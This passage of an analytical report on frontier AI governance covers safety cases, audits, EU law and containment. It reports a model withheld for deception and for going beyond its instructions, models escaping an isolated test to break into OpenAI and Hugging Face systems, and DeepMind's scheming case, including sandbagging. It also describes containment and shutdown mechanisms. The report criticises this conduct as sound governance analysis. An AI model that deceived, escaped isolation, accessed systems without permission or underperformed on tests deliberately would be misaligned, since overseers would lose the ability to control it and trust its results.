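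None of the three companies publishes the probability of catastrophe it would accept, which is the kind of number Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to set. The companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. This makes the criteria less dependable than a law, but it avoids a delay like the 20-year wait that followed the FAA advisory group's recommendations in 2001.

### The model OpenAI held back

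On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to a Reuters report that month, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend.

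The model's persistence made it both attractive to paying customers and unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a company releasing models at "breakneck speed": GPT-6 Astra came out earlier in September, and two more models followed the week before the cancellation. OpenAI's decision to hold back an expected major improvement during this run of releases is evidence that a company's own standards can withstand pressure to release. Boeing, by contrast, kept delivering aircraft with a warning that it knew did not work.

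A threshold set months earlier may have stopped the release, or a group of people may have stopped it because the results worried them. OpenAI's public explanation does not show which, since it gave no pass mark, no scores and no account of who made the decision or whether anyone objected. The published tiers don't show this either. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and they describe what a model is *able* to do, whereas the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests to me that judgement played a part.

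Circumstances also made the decision easier. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, it was under scrutiny after the break-in described below, and its executives were among those facing new pressure over safety the day before AI leaders were to meet President Trump. Such a decision would be harder if a rival were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but without comparable scores for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the standard that its predecessor missed.

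Publishing the scores would help, but readers would need to interpret them carefully. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. A known problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI partly addresses this by replaying records of its employees' coding sessions, so that the cases come from actual work. This resembles a hospital testing a sepsis model on its own patients, except that OpenAI's employees are not typical of its customers.

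### A break-in before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment the company believed was isolated. They got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. METR investigated independently and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

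The model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no release criterion, however strict, would have applied to it. OpenAI's governance framework covers models that the company has released, and only some risks from models in internal use. The people who set its scope left out part of the danger, as the 737 MAX assessment left out the sensor. The danger arose during the testing itself, so more testing is not always the answer to doubts about safety.

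OpenAI responded by stopping one part of its next model's training for two weeks, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned training run of that kind. The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so the changes affected operations as well as written policy.

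In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out different protections for three stages of a model's life. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
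| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies most on isolation during research because it believes nobody can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. The middle stage, when employees use the models, deserves as much attention as the public launch because the models can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk.

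A smaller incident in September shows where a fixed rule is better than judgement. A model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its software now stops the work automatically when an isolated model reaches the internet, and a central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nobody needs to know the context to see that an isolated model should not be online, and people can still use their judgement afterwards to decide whether to resume.

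### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing severe risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and restrictions on sale. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts tests like the one in July outside the Act, according to an October 2026 article in The Next Web about the Commission's inquiries.

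Their argument has an obvious basis in the text. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and lawmakers wanted researchers to be able to study dangerous systems without first meeting every requirement for selling them. If tests had to meet the safety standards for finished products, nobody could find out whether a model still in development was dangerous.

One counterargument from the Act's text is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended what happened. A better counterargument is that some of the Act's duties apply before launch. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for the most powerful class, which can happen during training. The exclusion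 would also be harder to claim for any model already on sale that took part in a test.

I find it hard to see why a research exemption should protect a company from scrutiny once its experiment has damaged someone else's property. But that is an argument about what the law should say, and a court might read the current wording differently.

The Commission has not ruled on the question. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also disclosed escapes, how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, a developer could comply fully with the Act even though the Act did not cover some of its most dangerous work.

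### Outsiders review DeepMind's safety case

OpenAI wants developers to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that each new level of ability makes such rigour difficult. DeepMind has already published a safety case, and an outside review by Barrett and colleagues shows that much work remains.

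DeepMind tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in, to do such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. The approach is clever because it does not require proving that the model's goals are good.

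Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They read it separately before discussing it, and identified for themselves how a model could cause harm before relying on DeepMind's analysis. They then looked for gaps in the logic, weighed the test results and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the case did not justify deployment. To counter confirmation bias, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

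DeepMind had not defined severe harm. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision or whether it was purely research.

The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software change sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. In each case, one accepted change and a failure of ordinary controls caused the disaster without any deception.

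CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers adopted for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage, so they do not prove that a scheming model could cause similar harm. But they undermine DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight keeps people from causing severe harm, since a harmful change that looks like a routine mistake might need very little stealth.

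The three counter-cases press on different points:

- **The tests.** They covered a narrow range of tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. Nor was it clear what tools and memory the model would have in real use.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind compared AI systems with employees, but copies of a model work faster, make the same mistakes at the same time, and can produce more than anyone could check.
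- **The organisation.** The case examined the model and neglected the company's own processes, although aviation and nuclear regulators never accept product tests alone.

Some arithmetic shows why sandbagging matters so much. Suppose that there is initially a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. A model without it fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time if it tries. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

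(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

Now suppose that a capable model would fail on purpose half the time. Its overall chance of failing rises to 52.5%, and the same test result leaves a chance of

(0.1 × 0.525) / (0.1 × 0.525 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 5.8%.

The danger is ten times greater, even though the test report is the same. The reviewers did not assign numbers to the real case because any figures would have been too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in use.

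The review has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and saw no confidential evidence, so some of the missing analysis may exist. They assessed the case against a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. The case was written without that method, so it unsurprisingly broke many of its rules. The reviewers also held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a real deployment decision. They acknowledge this, and they praise DeepMind for publishing enough detail to allow criticism.

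Their practical advice is mostly sound. A developer should state which decision a case supports, describe the system and its users, and say what would make the argument no longer valid. This last point is urgent because the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which companies are working to improve. Confidential evidence could go to trusted reviewers under controlled access. But one round of review took four person-months, and Google had released newer models by the time the results appeared. To affect a launch, reviewers will have to start long before it. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case helps only if the company uses it to understand risks and does not treat it as "a compliance deliverable", the mistake made with the Nimrod.

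### Audits with grades

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that independent auditors routinely check the companies, with secure access to confidential information. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models used internally, as well as the products on sale. The July break-in happened six months after this recommendation.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for every frontier developer. They want the leading companies to reach the next level soon, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's claims. At the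 highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

Grading is better than a simple pass because it makes a light inspection harder for a company to present as a thorough one. An audit's findings would also lapse automatically when their main assumptions stopped being true, which could happen within weeks. Something similar would have helped Epic's hospital customers.

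Audits risk becoming a "checkbox exercise", in the proposal's words. Companies would normally choose and pay their auditors, and one auditor under New York's hiring law had published no failures. Brundage and colleagues suggest banning companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, trying other ways of paying auditors, and creating a body to oversee them, like the one for American accounting firms. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without any loss of quality. I doubt that this is possible at first, because safety expertise was scarce even among Britain's defence contractors, and fewer people understand frontier models.

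OpenAI began a small version of the proposed audits in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes, and waiting periods for people who move between the company and the assessors. Staff from three of the four organisations helped to write the audit proposal, so they know what to ask for. But OpenAI grants this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and the pilot is too new to have shown whether the assessors could delay a release.

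### A checklist and a duty to have a healthy culture

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Much of the code's safety chapter could be turned into a checklist. A company must write a framework, define risk tiers, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy these requirements.

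The Code also requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture. This rule is goal-based, and inspectors cannot measure culture directly, so the Code offers signs to look for. Leaders should make their expectations clear, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and pay should not encourage excessive risks. An anonymous survey can show whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns.

I think the culture requirement is worth having, even though a company could run the survey, file the results and change nothing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA, and an anonymous survey might have alerted a regulator before the crashes. Giving employees specific rights would do more than general encouragement. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, although the internal Safety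 Advisory Group decides when people disagree. The Code would be stronger if regulators could see the proposals that the group rejected.

### Rules and judgement inside the models

Developers face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave. They can give it fixed rules, or they can train it to understand the purpose of the rules and work out what to do. This report has so far used "contextual judgement" to mean the judgement of a person who knows the setting, so a model's judgement does not qualify. But an agent working alone for hours will meet situations that nobody listed, and something has to determine what it does in them.

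OpenAI moved towards judgement in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganised its description of intended model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Its reason is essentially Aristotle's, that instructions cannot cover every case, so a more capable model needs to infer what people would have wanted. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

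Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the following month that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. On that view, limits should apply however good the model's judgement is, just as a bank does not let even its best employee move unlimited sums alone.

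The two companies' approaches are closer than this suggests. OpenAI keeps firm boundaries for its models, and instructions remain the usual guide to what people want. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Neither document can show how a model will actually behave.

Recent events favour Microsoft's order of priorities for a small group of actions. Breaking out of isolation, resisting shutdown and using accounts without permission are easy to describe, can do great harm, and are almost never what the user needs. A model that concludes one of these actions is justified is much more likely to be wrong than to have found a real exception. For most other decisions, such as how frankly to answer a frightened patient, a fixed rule would work badly and OpenAI's approach makes more sense.

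Microsoft's rule will still be difficult to teach to models. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its instructions, and developers that reward models mainly for finishing will keep producing models like this. If Microsoft is serious about the rule, its tests will have to give full marks to a model that stops, explains what is blocking it and leaves the task unfinished.
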